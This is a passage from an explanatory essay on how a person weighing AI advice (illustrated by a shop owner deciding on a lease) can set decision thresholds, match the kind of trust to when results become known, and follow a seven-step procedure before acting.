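### The cost of distrust

Refusing costs her little only because she can carry on as before. Suppose the landlord will no longer renew each year, and moving the shop would cost her £30,000. Compared with moving, signing the fixed lease would gain her £40,000 if it is the right choice and lose her £60,000 if it is wrong. The threshold falls from 90 to 60 per cent, so she should now sign on the same 86 per cent evidence.

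Lange warns that irrational scepticism about AI could lead people to reject its judgments in favour of less reliable human ones. If the shop owner ignores an AI system that is right 70 per cent of the time and instead follows a brother-in-law who is right 60 per cent of the time, she will make ten more mistakes in every hundred decisions. Participants in the study by Kovach and colleagues lost accuracy in a similar way when judging ages from photographs.

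The loss from not using AI advice depends on what people would do instead. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, people who used search engines and other ordinary sources did at least as well as people with a chatbot, so avoiding the chatbot would not have left people worse off. But someone with a £300 dispute is unlikely to pay a solicitor £1,500, and may have to choose between AI advice and a guess. If a mistake would be equally bad either way, even an adviser who is right 60 per cent of the time is better than tossing a coin.

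### An order of work

The kind of trust that should count most depends on when the user will find out whether the advice was right.

| When she will know | What should count most | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Soon, as with the card terminal | Outcome-based trust | Her own scored results on similar questions |
| Late, as with the rent forecast | Reputational trust | Audits or trials that measured what happened to other people |
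| Never, as with whether five fixed years beat yearly renewal | Expertise-based trust | Reasons she can check, and the judgment of a qualified person who has to answer for it |

Signs of expertise are the weakest of these reasons to trust an AI system's advice, so advice that a user can never check should clear the threshold for acting on it by a wide margin. If researchers have run a good trial with people like the user, its results should count for more than how expert the answer seems, even if the user will never know how their own case would otherwise have turned out.

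She can then take the steps in this order:

1. Write down what she would do without the advice, and what she could gain or lose by following it. Use these amounts to work out the threshold.
2. Tell the system about her plans and ask what it has assumed about her aims.
3. Decide whether she will learn the result soon, late or never, and estimate the chance that the advice is right from the kind of trust that fits. Use the other two kinds to adjust the estimate.
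4. Check what she can, and lower the estimate if the question is unlike those the system has answered well, if it keeps making errors or if a good adviser disagrees.
5. If the decision is still close and the stakes justify the cost, get the most independent second opinion she can afford.
6. Act if the estimate is above the threshold and would stay above it if the system were somewhat less reliable than she thinks. Otherwise, look for a smaller or reversible step, wait for evidence that is on its way, or refuse the advice.
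7. Enter the advice in her log before acting on it.
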